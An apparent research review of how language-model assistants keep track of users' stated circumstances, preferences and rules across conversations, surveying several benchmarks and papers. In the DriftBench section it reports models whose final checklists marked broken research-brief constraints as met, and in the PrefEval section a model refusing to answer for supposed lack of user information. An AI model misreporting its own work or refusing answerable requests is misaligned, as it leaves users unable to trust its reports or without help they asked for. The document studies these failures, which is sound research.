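Ignoring the prompt is sometimes right. If the prompt says that Messi plays basketball, an assistant that still answers "football" serves most users well. But if a user says they have no oven, the assistant has no better source. Nothing it learned in training indicates that this particular person owns one, so the remark conflicts only with the answer it would usually give.

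This difference should make the user's remark easier to accept. If tuned models reject short falsehoods because they have become better at recognising them, there is no reason to expect them to reject a plausible statement about someone's kitchen. The results of Pandere and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that tuning makes assistants ignore what users say about themselves.

In another way, the remark is harder to use. Most tests of knowledge conflict put the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to copy "Herat" or "basketball". A remark about having no oven doesn't contain a recipe, so the assistant has to work out what it implies for a request that doesn't mention ovens. An assistant that follows a single false sentence in the prompt 99% of the time could still fail to make that inference.

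The quotation test of Goyal and colleagues comes closest to the oven example. "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" isn't false, and the instruction to write it conflicts only with a familiar phrase. Reliance on the prompt rose and fell there too, so their finding isn't limited to false claims. It is also the test where false passages in the training data didn't help, which suggests that teaching a model to accept surprising facts doesn't teach it to depart from a habit. The match is imperfect because a famous quotation has one completion that the model has seen many times, while there are many recipes for chicken thighs. The instruction in the quotation test also came in the same message as the task.

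Later stages of training may not remove such habits. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models overrode explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns. This resembles the oven recipe more closely than a mistake about a capital city does.

A small change to the method of Pandere and colleagues would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give base and tuned models the prompt "My sister plays the sport of basketball. My sister plays the sport of". The models have no stored fact about the sister, so scepticism about falsehoods can't affect the result. If the tuned models still said "basketball" much less often than the base models, tuning would have weakened copying from the prompt more generally. To test whether the models also apply the statement, researchers could ask what to buy the sister for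 her birthday and compare the suggestions with and without it.

### Evidence about the preference stage

These experiments mostly don't test preference training on its own. Goyal and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Pandere and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their main test, compared base models with finished assistants, so their results don't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

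*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. Its DPO run used 4,500 knowledge-conflict pairs whose preferred answer followed the prompt. On new questions of the same type, DPO raised the rate at which five models followed the prompt from 36–59% to 94–98%, counting only cases where they gave one of the two competing answers. The gain was much smaller on a different set of questions, where the smallest model went from 56% to 65%. SFT on conflicting examples took the same model to 62%.

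DPO therefore transferred only partly to new material, where it did only slightly better than SFT. The DPO and SFT runs also differed in their data and amount of training, so the advantage may not come from DPO itself. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to ordinary reading questions improved those answers but barely changed what the model did in a conflict.

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed models through SFT and DPO on general-purpose data. On two sets of conflicting passages, the small Llama model they trained themselves followed the supplied text in roughly 80% to 90% of its answers throughout both stages, so DPO on ordinary preference pairs did not greatly change its use of the prompt.

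Wangsajaya and colleagues found that all the models they studied became more likely during SFT to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO returned the small Llama model to roughly where it had been before SFT. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on different preference data, DPO instead strengthened the dependence on similar wording. They attribute this to the second dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed more in how similar their wording was.

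A model that relies on similar wording to find relevant text in a passage may do the same in a conversation. If so, it would be most likely to miss a user's earlier remark when the new request gives no hint that the remark is relevant. For example, "what can I make with these chicken thighs?" shares no words with the remark "The new flat has no oven", while "what can I bake in the oven?" repeats "oven". Preference training could make the problem better or worse, depending on the preference pairs.

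## Simulated conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages, so an assistant has to combine each new detail with the earlier ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did much worse on the same tasks when the details arrived one at a time than when they arrived in a single message. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named it an Outstanding Paper. The researchers show in detail how assistants go wrong, but they tested only finished assistants, so their results don't isolate the effect of preference training.

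### Splitting one request into pieces

In the first version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi (2025) illustrate the method with a school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The split version has five pieces. The first is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The others give his opponent, his speed, his target of 60 and the melting. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It opens with the first piece and then reveals at most one more per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best and rewording it slightly. If the melting comes last, the assistant may already have answered "three hours" and must then correct it.

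The researchers don't warn the assistant that more details will follow. The conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the user has no pieces left to give. The researchers score every attempt at a full answer and count the best one, which favours the split version because an assistant that gets the whole request at once has only one attempt.

The study uses five conditions:

| Condition | What the user sends | Purpose |
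|---|---|---|
| Full | The original request in one message | Shows whether the model can do the task at all |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | Rules out the rewording, or information lost in it, as the cause of a drop |
| Split ("sharded") | One piece per message | The main test |
| Recap | A split conversation, then a message restating every piece | If scores stay low, scattered details can't be the only cause |
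| Snowball | Each message repeats all earlier pieces and adds one | Does the same with reminders throughout |

### How much the models lost

Laban and Hayashi's team ran 15 models on about 600 tasks, ten times each in the first three conditions. The table shows the published scores averaged across the models. Scores for the first four tasks are percentages of correct answers, and scores for the last two are quality ratings from 0 to 100.

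| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solving maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Splitting the request lowered the score in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, and raised it by 0.2 points in the other. When the pieces were joined into a single message, models kept 95% of the full score on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Reasoning models did no better than others. In split conversations, o3 kept 64% of its full score and DeepSeek R1 kept 61%.

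The paper gives two figures for the loss that don't seem to agree. Its abstract reports an average drop of 39%, while its introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% in relative terms. The 39% follows from the results table. The researchers divided the split score by the full score for each model and task, and on average the models kept 61% of their full score. The simple average of all the scores falls from about 66 to 39, a drop of roughly 26 points. That is close to the introduction's 25, but the 90% and 65% do not follow from the table.

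The relative figure also gives a lot of weight to tasks with low scores. GPT-4o's fall from 24 to 11 on summaries counts twice as much as its fall from 94 to 68 on maths.

This can happen even in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse when the researchers split the request into just two pieces. But several messages don't always cause a loss. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and wanted an English translation, neither model did noticeably worse than with the whole document. New sentences only add to a translation, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

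### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ask whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For the scores S from ten runs of the same task, they define:

Aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S

Unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude therefore measures how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Suppose a model gets 60% of runs right across ten tasks. If it always solves six tasks and never solves the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of the tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, both figures are 90.

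Average aptitude fell roughly 15% between the full and split conditions, from about 76 to 65, while unreliability rose 112%, from about 24 to 50. The models could still do most of the tasks in their best runs but often failed in other runs.

Unreliability scores need careful interpretation when answers are either right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten gets the maximum unreliability score of 100, and so does one that solves it in eight. The score can therefore rise sharply just because a model goes from nearly always solving each problem to solving it some of the time. Such a rise shows that the model can still solve the problems, but not that randomness caused its failures.

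Reducing randomness made split conversations only somewhat more reliable, since a small early difference can change the rest of a conversation. With both the assistant and the simulated user at the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability in split conversations fell from 41 to 30. With the full request, the same change reduced it from 18 to 3.

### Four behaviours that may explain the loss

Laban and colleagues blame four connected behaviours, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others: assistants write long replies, offer final answers too early, make wrong assumptions about missing details, and rely too much on their own earlier attempts.

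Success is most strongly associated with when the assistant first attempts an answer. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of this difference may come from the design, because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt is always in the last message.

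The researchers sorted each model's ten runs on each task by the length of the assistant's replies. On coding, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55 and those with the longest scored 43. Five of the six tasks showed this pattern, and the exception was calling software tools. The comparison is between runs of the same task, so harder tasks can't explain it. But the replies could still be long because the conversation had already gone wrong.

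The study inferred wrong assumptions from the length of the answers instead of counting them directly. Answers grew as the conversation went on, until final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full request. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. This would happen if the assistant guessed at a missing detail, built the guess into its program, and kept that code after the user supplied the real detail.

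In the summary task, each message added new documents and the assistant had to cite its sources, so the citations give some direct evidence of which messages it neglected. In the eighth summary, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest message and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Assistants may therefore be more likely to miss a detail from the middle of a conversation, although this task used long documents rather than short remarks.

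Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how the assistant's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished split conversations from five models, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Filler as long as the original replies worked about as well as the single word, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

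That is a small gain, since these models scored about 19 points lower on average with a split request than with a full one. The average also combines opposite effects. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on calling software tools but lowered them by 13 on coding, where the earlier work was evidently useful. The test may understate the harm done by the earlier replies, because it left the user's messages unchanged. For example, a user's "yes" to a question from the assistant now followed the word "Acknowledged" instead of the question.

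Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations where splitting the request had worsened the result. On tasks with right and wrong answers, at least one replacement corrected the final answer in 76 of 157 conversations. Some of these successes were probably luck, since each conversation got several tries and repeated runs didn't always give the same result. Still, a single bad reply early on seems able to make the final answer wrong.

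### Repeating what the user said

If the only problem were that assistants lose track of scattered details, repeating the details should solve it. Laban and colleagues tried repeating them with two models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Split | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

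The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. The snowball condition recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. A recap is hard to use in practice, because it's unclear in advance which of the user's messages will be the last. The recap message also included a statement that the assistant's earlier answers were wrong, so repetition alone may not explain the full recovery.

In both conditions, the user's final message contained every detail in the concatenated list, yet scores were still 14 to 26 points lower than with the list. The assistant no longer had to find or combine details from earlier messages, so something else in the conversation must have lowered the scores, most plausibly its own failed attempts.

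Harder problems don't account for this. GPT-4o failed in 41% of split conversations, and the recap fixed about 43% of those failures. Judging by its score on concatenated lists, the model would have solved at least 78% of the failed problems in a new conversation. The researchers therefore advise users who are stuck to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

Repeating the details while keeping the assistant's replies recovered up to half the loss. Removing the replies while leaving the details scattered recovered much less, although that experiment used different models and stricter scoring. Both the scattering of the details and the assistant's replies therefore seem to matter.

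When the researchers gave GPT-4o a general warning that the user might leave things out and told it that it could ask for clarification, its average rose by only one point.

### The "average user" explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that guessing early is a sensible strategy for a model trained to be helpful, because preference training often penalises evasive replies. The model guesses what a typical user would want. But people express themselves differently, and when a user sends a fragment as a correction, the model may read it as acceptance of its guess.

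They express this as a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum is over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task once it knows what the task is, and the second is its ability to work out the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think only the second gets much worse in split conversations. They add that larger models and better training can't fix this, because the conversation lacks the information needed to tell what the user means.

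That last step is true early in a split conversation but not at the end, when the user has supplied every piece. Models do nearly as well with a list of those pieces as with the original request. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small assistants to answer split maths problems as they already answered complete ones, and the assistants regained 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

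Liu and colleagues propose having a second model, the Mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers instead. A third model writes a short list of rules for the Mediator by comparing failed split conversations with successful full requests, using only five examples per task.

The Mediator was tested on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with full requests, 48.5% with split ones, and 72.6% with split ones and the Mediator. On split requests, the Mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 60.8% to 81.9%. It recovered between 55% and 62% of the score each model lost when requests were split.

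GPT-4o-mini scored 54.7% with a summary of the conversation and 56.5% with a memory system that retrieves facts the user has mentioned. Both scores are only slightly better than with no help. Here too, having the facts available was not enough for the model to apply them.

The recovery is good evidence that rewriting helps, but weak evidence for the "average user" explanation. In the paper's printed example, the Mediator's rules are to gather the user's details and ignore the assistant's replies. These rules don't describe any particular person's habits, and one simulated user produced all the conversations. The Mediator may work because it automatically builds something like the concatenated list and removes the assistant's failed attempts, which would fit Laban and colleagues' explanation just as well.

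Liu and colleagues also consider it significant that models of every size suffer a similar "degradation" of about 60%, which they attribute to a shared picture of the average user. But the models kept about 60% of their score and lost about 40%. The similar losses could also have other causes, such as similar training text.

The paper compares no model before and after preference training, so the role it gives that training is an inference. The inference is plausible, because raters' preference for long, complete answers would encourage two of the four behaviours. In the nearest test so far, earlier conversation hurt Olmo 3 7B's performance slightly less after DPO than before it, which is weak evidence against the inference, but the final requests in that test didn't depend on what came earlier. Running the full, concatenated and split conditions before and after DPO would be a more direct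 test.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, but some lose less than older ones. Li and colleagues used the same six kinds of task and found a drop of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with full requests but did not have the smallest drop, so the order of the models' drops did not match their general ability. These figures can't be compared with those from the original study, in which GPT-4o lost about 28 points, because that study used more randomness and counted the best attempt instead of the last.

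Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the method to questions that require several facts, with a search system supplying documents at each turn. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Across ten models, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude hardly fell. Much of the loss here came from the rewording, because several search systems found fewer of the right documents when the question was phrased as a series of remarks.

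*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy still dropped by as much as 65%, even though the models had the whole conversation in their context.

The newest figures, from November, are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups that depended on the earlier dialogue. But the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones, and the judge didn't see the tool results from earlier requests, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the conversation.

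### A user who never objects

In all the split conversations, the simulated user responds to a wrong answer by supplying the next detail, without saying that the answer is wrong or that the assistant has misunderstood. Clark and Schaefer observed that between people, letting an answer stand usually counts as accepting it. Suppose the user asks for a list of large stores, the assistant assumes that "large" refers to floor area, and the user then says to return only the names. The assistant has some reason to think its assumption was right.

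One of Liu and colleagues' example rules makes up for this by treating the user as dissatisfied unless they explicitly approved the previous answer. That rule suits the simulated user, but it could annoy a real user who says nothing because the answer was fine.

The simulation can therefore show how well an assistant combines details without help from the user. It also treats every model in much the same way, so it is useful for comparing models or training stages. It can't show how often people run into the problem. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users misunderstand things, give up, or never supply every detail. But real users can also object, rephrase or start again. Such repairs appear in logs of real use and would reduce the loss. Real users also don't always split their requests. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people who had to pass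 on a given task through a chat revealed all of it 34% of the time.

These conversations are also a poor test of whether an assistant asks for missing information, because the simulated user reveals every piece whether or not the assistant asks. A good question mostly changes the order in which the pieces arrive. An assistant that replied "go on" until the user had finished would do about as well as one that asked the right questions. Training on such conversations could therefore make an assistant wait too long. Chen and colleagues saw this after the first stage of their training, when their models tended to put off answering even after they had enough information.

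The order of events also differs from the oven example. In most split conversations, the assistant attempts an answer before learning of a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. In the oven example, the user says they have no oven before asking for a recipe, so the assistant has no earlier recipe to stick to. It has already said that many good meals need only two gas rings, so relying on its own earlier words should help it avoid the mistake.

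## Tests of whether a stated preference or rule governs later answers

In several benchmarks, as in the oven example, the user states a constraint and later makes a request that depends on it. Results vary widely with the model, the scoring and the form of the question.

### A preference, some unrelated talk and a question

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs 1,000 preferences with questions on 20 everyday topics, such as travel and shopping. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where jazz venues are an obvious suggestion. The researchers chose questions for which a standard answer would probably go against the preference. A model that ignored the preference should therefore score close to zero, so a high score is good evidence that the user's statement had an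 effect.

Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs. The user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options the assistant offers, or mentions it in passing in a conversation about something else. The researchers then insert up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question. Claude 3 Sonnet judges the written answers, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5%.

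Accuracy fell quickly as more turns separated the question from the preference, even when the user had stated the preference outright. It dropped from about 80% to below 30% with only five turns in between, and was close to zero with 30 or more. The table gives results for three of the strongest models of 2024 on questions about restaurants. The reminder is an instruction to consider the user's earlier preference.

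| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With ten turns between the stated preference and the question, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 7% to 91%, so the model could clearly find the preference and work out what it implied, but did not do so unprompted. With 300 turns in between, the same reminder did not help Gemini or Claude, so they probably had trouble finding the preference at all. Only o1-preview, a reasoning model, could still find it.

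The inserted talk may make PrefEval harder than an ordinary conversation. It comes from real chats between many people and 25 models, so the final question could seem to come from someone new. A user who has talked about cooking throughout gives the assistant more reason to connect the chicken thighs with the missing oven.

The researchers also sorted the errors into four types. Without a reminder, most failed answers at ten turns contradicted the preference and didn't mention it. Zhao and colleagues call this being unaware of the preference, but not mentioning a preference is weak evidence of that, since a preference can influence an answer without overriding a habit. Reminders and similar prompts made these errors less common and other errors more common. Some answers acknowledged the right preference and then contradicted it. Others invented a preference the user never expressed. Claude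 3 Sonnet often gave an unhelpful reply, refusing to answer because it supposedly lacked information about the user.

Models did much better when they only had to choose an answer than when they had to write one. After about 3,000 tokens of conversation, or roughly ten turns, six models picked the one suitable option out of four between 42% and 74% of the time without a reminder, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to write an answer at the same distance, most models scored below 10%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.73 across models, prompts and distances, so multiple choice is a usable shortcut for ranking models, but it greatly overstates how often a user would get a suitable answer.

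### Newer models and less direct statements

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, suggest that this gap arises because models can find the right answer by comparing the options. If a user dislikes seafood and three of the four restaurants specialise in it, a model can pick out the fourth without any information about the user. The researchers therefore also tested models on the same questions and options, but showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable. Scores were then much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

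The RealPref benchmark has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. It tests seven models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Users express ten of their preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several conversations. In the least direct version, the user tries something willingly in an early conversation and complains about it in later ones, so the model has to connect the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 rates each written answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, fit and general quality.

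GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well above the other five models on written answers, but their scores also fell most when users were less direct or the conversation was longer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models' scores changed less because those models rarely used the preferences in the first place. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in April 2026, so the problem is not confined to old models.

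The researchers also separated the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the distance between the preference and the question. They made two versions of about 142,000 tokens each. One spread the irrelevant talk through the whole history, and the other put most of it just before the question. Scores were lower in the second version, so distance matters even when the total length stays the same.

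The remaining three preferences of each user never appear in the conversation, but a model can infer them. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may well want eco-friendly cleaning products too. Models did worse on these preferences than on those the user had expressed. However, with a reminder, the five weaker models did better on the inferred preferences than they had on the expressed ones without one. For these models, taking the user's preferences into account without a reminder seems to be a bigger obstacle than inferring them.

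RealPref's awareness rating can underrate models that use a preference without mentioning it. If a user has no oven, suggesting a stew would earn less than suggesting the same stew and explaining that it doesn't need an oven. PrefEval's accuracy score doesn't have this problem, since it requires only a helpful answer that respects the preference. The RealPref results also come from a single run of each test.

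### Research briefs under pressure

A budget limit or a minimum sample size can be checked more strictly than a preference about restaurants, which leaves room for interpretation. *Models Recall What They Violate* reports an experiment in which models developed ideas under a fixed brief, and a revised version adds a second judge for the main comparison. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) wrote 38 research briefs in 24 fields for this benchmark, DriftBench. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief is about whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, and excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

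Seven models worked on the briefs under four conditions, which gave 2,116 usable runs:

- The model writes a single proposal.
- The model writes six versions, and the user mostly just says "Continue."
- The model writes six versions under pressure. The user asks it to make the idea more novel and publishable, strengthen the design, add one more component, and tighten the causal story.
- The user applies the same pressure but twice asks the model to reflect on the brief.

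After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to restate the brief. The main conversation continued without this question. Because the brief was still in the context, the question tests whether the model can reproduce the rules at the moment its proposal departs from them, rather than whether it remembers them. In every run where a length limit didn't cut off the last restatement, the model reproduced at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves.

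Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged the same final proposals. The table's middle columns show the share of runs under pressure in which the model could restate the brief but had broken or stretched at least one hard constraint. The last column shows the average share of a brief's constraints that Opus found broken or stretched when checking them one by one.

| Model | Runs, judged by Opus 4.6 | Runs, judged by GPT-5.4 | Constraints |
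|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The judges differ mainly in strictness. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 4, and a run counts if it stretches even one constraint. Pressure lowered the average score by almost the same amount with both judges, from 3.77 for single proposals to 3.45 according to Opus, and from 3.24 to 2.90 according to GPT-5.4. The claim that pressure makes models less faithful to the brief is therefore much more secure than any particular percentage in the table.

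Pressure doesn't explain all the failures in the table, because some first proposals already break a constraint. In one run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum population at 1,000 instead of 10,000 in its first proposal and kept that figure to the end. After the fifth turn it correctly restated the limit as 10,000, but its final proposal listed the limit as 1,000 and marked it as met.

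The effect of pressure can be calculated from the published scores for three models. Opus scored every run of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro either 4 (every constraint fully met) or 3 (one constraint stretched), so a fall of 0.01 in a model's average means that one more run in a hundred stretched a constraint. Under pressure, the averages fell by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.17 respectively, so the share of runs that stretched a constraint rose by about 1, 5 and 17 percentage points. Pressure therefore accounts for very little of GPT-5.4's 7.9% but most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 25%.

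Opus judged that 91% of the runs counted as failures had stretched a constraint rather than clearly violated it. This distinction is unreliable, though. Opus scored the measles proposal as a stretch, although a study that admits counties with 1,000 residents plainly breaks a minimum of 10,000. In a test on five of the models, Kruthof gave the judge a more sceptical prompt, and it scored 87% of such runs as containing a violation.

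Four people, including Kruthof, rated proposals without knowing the model or the condition. They found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of the single proposals (2 of 26) and 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure (15 of 41). They also found more violations than the model judge had. The samples are small, and the raters differed widely in strictness. One flagged 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, and another flagged 86. But several raters assessed each proposal, and the difference between conditions is large enough to take seriously.

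Some of these departures could be reasonable cooperation, because a user who asks the model to "add one more component" may seem to be relaxing the brief, since an extra component usually costs money. Under pressure, models broke or stretched 25.7% of resource limits but only 3.6% of prohibitions, which fits this reading. The evidence is weak, because only seven constraints were resource limits and models often missed those without pressure too.

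Other details suggest that the wording explains only part of the effect. Kruthof had instructed the models to refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint, and to say so. Opus also scored each turn for two models, GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 didn't drift. For Flash-Lite, the share of proposals with a broken or stretched constraint rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, and reached 87% by turn 5. Most of the rise came at turn 2, when the request was for something more novel and publishable, which gives the model little reason to ignore a budget. The request for another component didn't come until turn 4.

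The models' own checklists are stronger evidence. A model that took the request as permission could tell the user that the study now needs a larger budget. In the five commercial models, the judge found 282 departures from a constraint in runs with pressure. The model's final checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223. A model openly renegotiated only twice. Even if the user would have accepted a larger study, a checklist that wrongly marks the constraint as met leaves them unable to decide.

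Kruthof argues that deference to the latest message can't be the whole explanation, because models given identical prompts behaved very differently. That doesn't follow, since some models may be more deferential than others. Asking the models to reflect on the brief lowered the rate for Qwen from 55% to 36% but hardly changed it for Llama, which went from 93% to 92%. Reminders seem to help more when a model has overlooked a preference than when it is revising a long document under other demands.

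### One rule over many turns

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, the October 2026 study with the $50 limit on recommendations, found little sign that assistants gradually stop following a rule as a conversation gets longer, up to turn 12. Its main test gave seven models one lasting rule per conversation, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points. Success averaged 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12.

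Of the 875 answers, 79 failed. In 70 of those cases (88.6%), the model could still state the rule when the researchers asked in a copy of the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced none. The other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures, so the pattern isn't limited to Gemini, although most of them rarely failed.

The prompts in the study's appendix put the rule in the system message, where a developer's instructions go, so the study may not show how models treat something a user mentions in passing. Some of the published scores also conflict. GPT-5.4 mini has an overall success rate of 98.4%, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%, which makes the study's comparison between kinds of rule hard to trust.

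A model that can state a rule but still breaks it may have tried to follow it and failed. In a further test with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns, all five failures on number rules at turn 50 involved rules that required the model to count something in its own answer, so the models may have miscounted. Avoiding oven recipes for a user who has no oven, by contrast, takes no skill that the assistant lacks.

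Recall tests can also miss rules that a model is following. In a small check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in six out of ten answers but restated it only once. In one example, it refused to say what the rule was while obeying it. The researchers had asked it to list all its active instructions, which may have looked like an attempt to extract confidential ones.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *SEQUOR* that models followed users' rules steadily less often over conversations in which invented users asked 50 everyday questions in a row. They took the rules from real chats, where users had asked assistants to avoid pronouns, for example, or to be snarky. They kept only rules that models usually broke when nobody had stated them, so a model can't score well just by answering normally.

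Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns with one rule given at the start, and by 38% with three. It fell by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time, but that figure compares a turn with one rule to a turn with three. In a fairer comparison, between conversations with the same three rules in force, models did worse if the rules had come one by one than if they had come together. This is discouraging for ordinary use, because people often reveal their circumstances gradually.

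The accuracy of the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by up to 12% with a single rule and ended below 60% with three. Some of the average decline may have occurred because the rule was no longer in the model's context. When a conversation outgrew that context, the researchers' software dropped the oldest messages, which may have included the rule. The rules also concern form and style. An instruction to avoid pronouns affects every sentence, unlike a fact such as the user having no oven, which matters only occasionally.

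### When the user changes the rule

Models seem fairly good at updating when the user clearly announces the change. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tested this by having the user withdraw or revise a rule, for example by asking for answers to end in "DONE" instead of "END". The models followed the old rule in only one of 35 answers. When the researchers added a note that still listed the old rule as active, the models followed the old rule in 26 of the 35 answers. With a corrected note, they never followed the old rule.

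Reminders can do harm when they are out of date. If a memory feature keeps repeating that the user has two gas rings after the user has said one is broken, the assistant may follow the reminder instead of the newer information.

In the SEQUOR conversations where the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level with each new rule. Each new rule came in the same message as a question, so this recovery only required the model to follow a fresh instruction. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first rule. Canaverde and colleagues did not establish why. The old rule might have interfered with the new one, or the longer conversation might have made the rule harder to follow.

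PrefEval also tests a less explicit kind of change, in which the user expresses one preference and later a conflicting one without saying that the first no longer holds. With a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the later preference more often when the earlier one conflicted with it than when the earlier one was unrelated. Adding unrelated preferences also made the model follow the user's preference more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that several preferences draw more attention to what the user wants. A conflicting preference also raises the same topic twice, which may make it easier to find again.

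### Lost words and ignored words

In most of these tests, the user's statement was still in the context when the model answered. The remedy is different when the software has removed the statement. The experiment in which an agent deleted emails was part of a larger study of summarised conversations. Wang and colleagues designed that study to distinguish between cases where the summary lost a rule and cases where the model disregarded it.

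They inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks of about 100,000 tokens, and had several models summarise them. They then asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the rule. Their measure resembles the with-and-without comparison:

(score after the summary − score without the rule) / (score with the rule restated − score without the rule)

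A result of 1 means the summary preserved the rule's full effect, and 0 means the effect disappeared. The restated rule comes between the summary and the question.

After an ordinary summary, models chose the answer that respected the rule about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers restated the rule, models chose that answer 94% to 98% of the time, so nearly all the failures in this test came from losing the rule. Rules near the end of the conversation usually survived better. Calling a rule important helped somewhat, for instance raising one summariser's retention from 9% to 22% in tool-use sessions. Summaries also lost rules the researchers had not inserted. No method preserved more than 28.6% of 126 constraints already present in real programming tasks.

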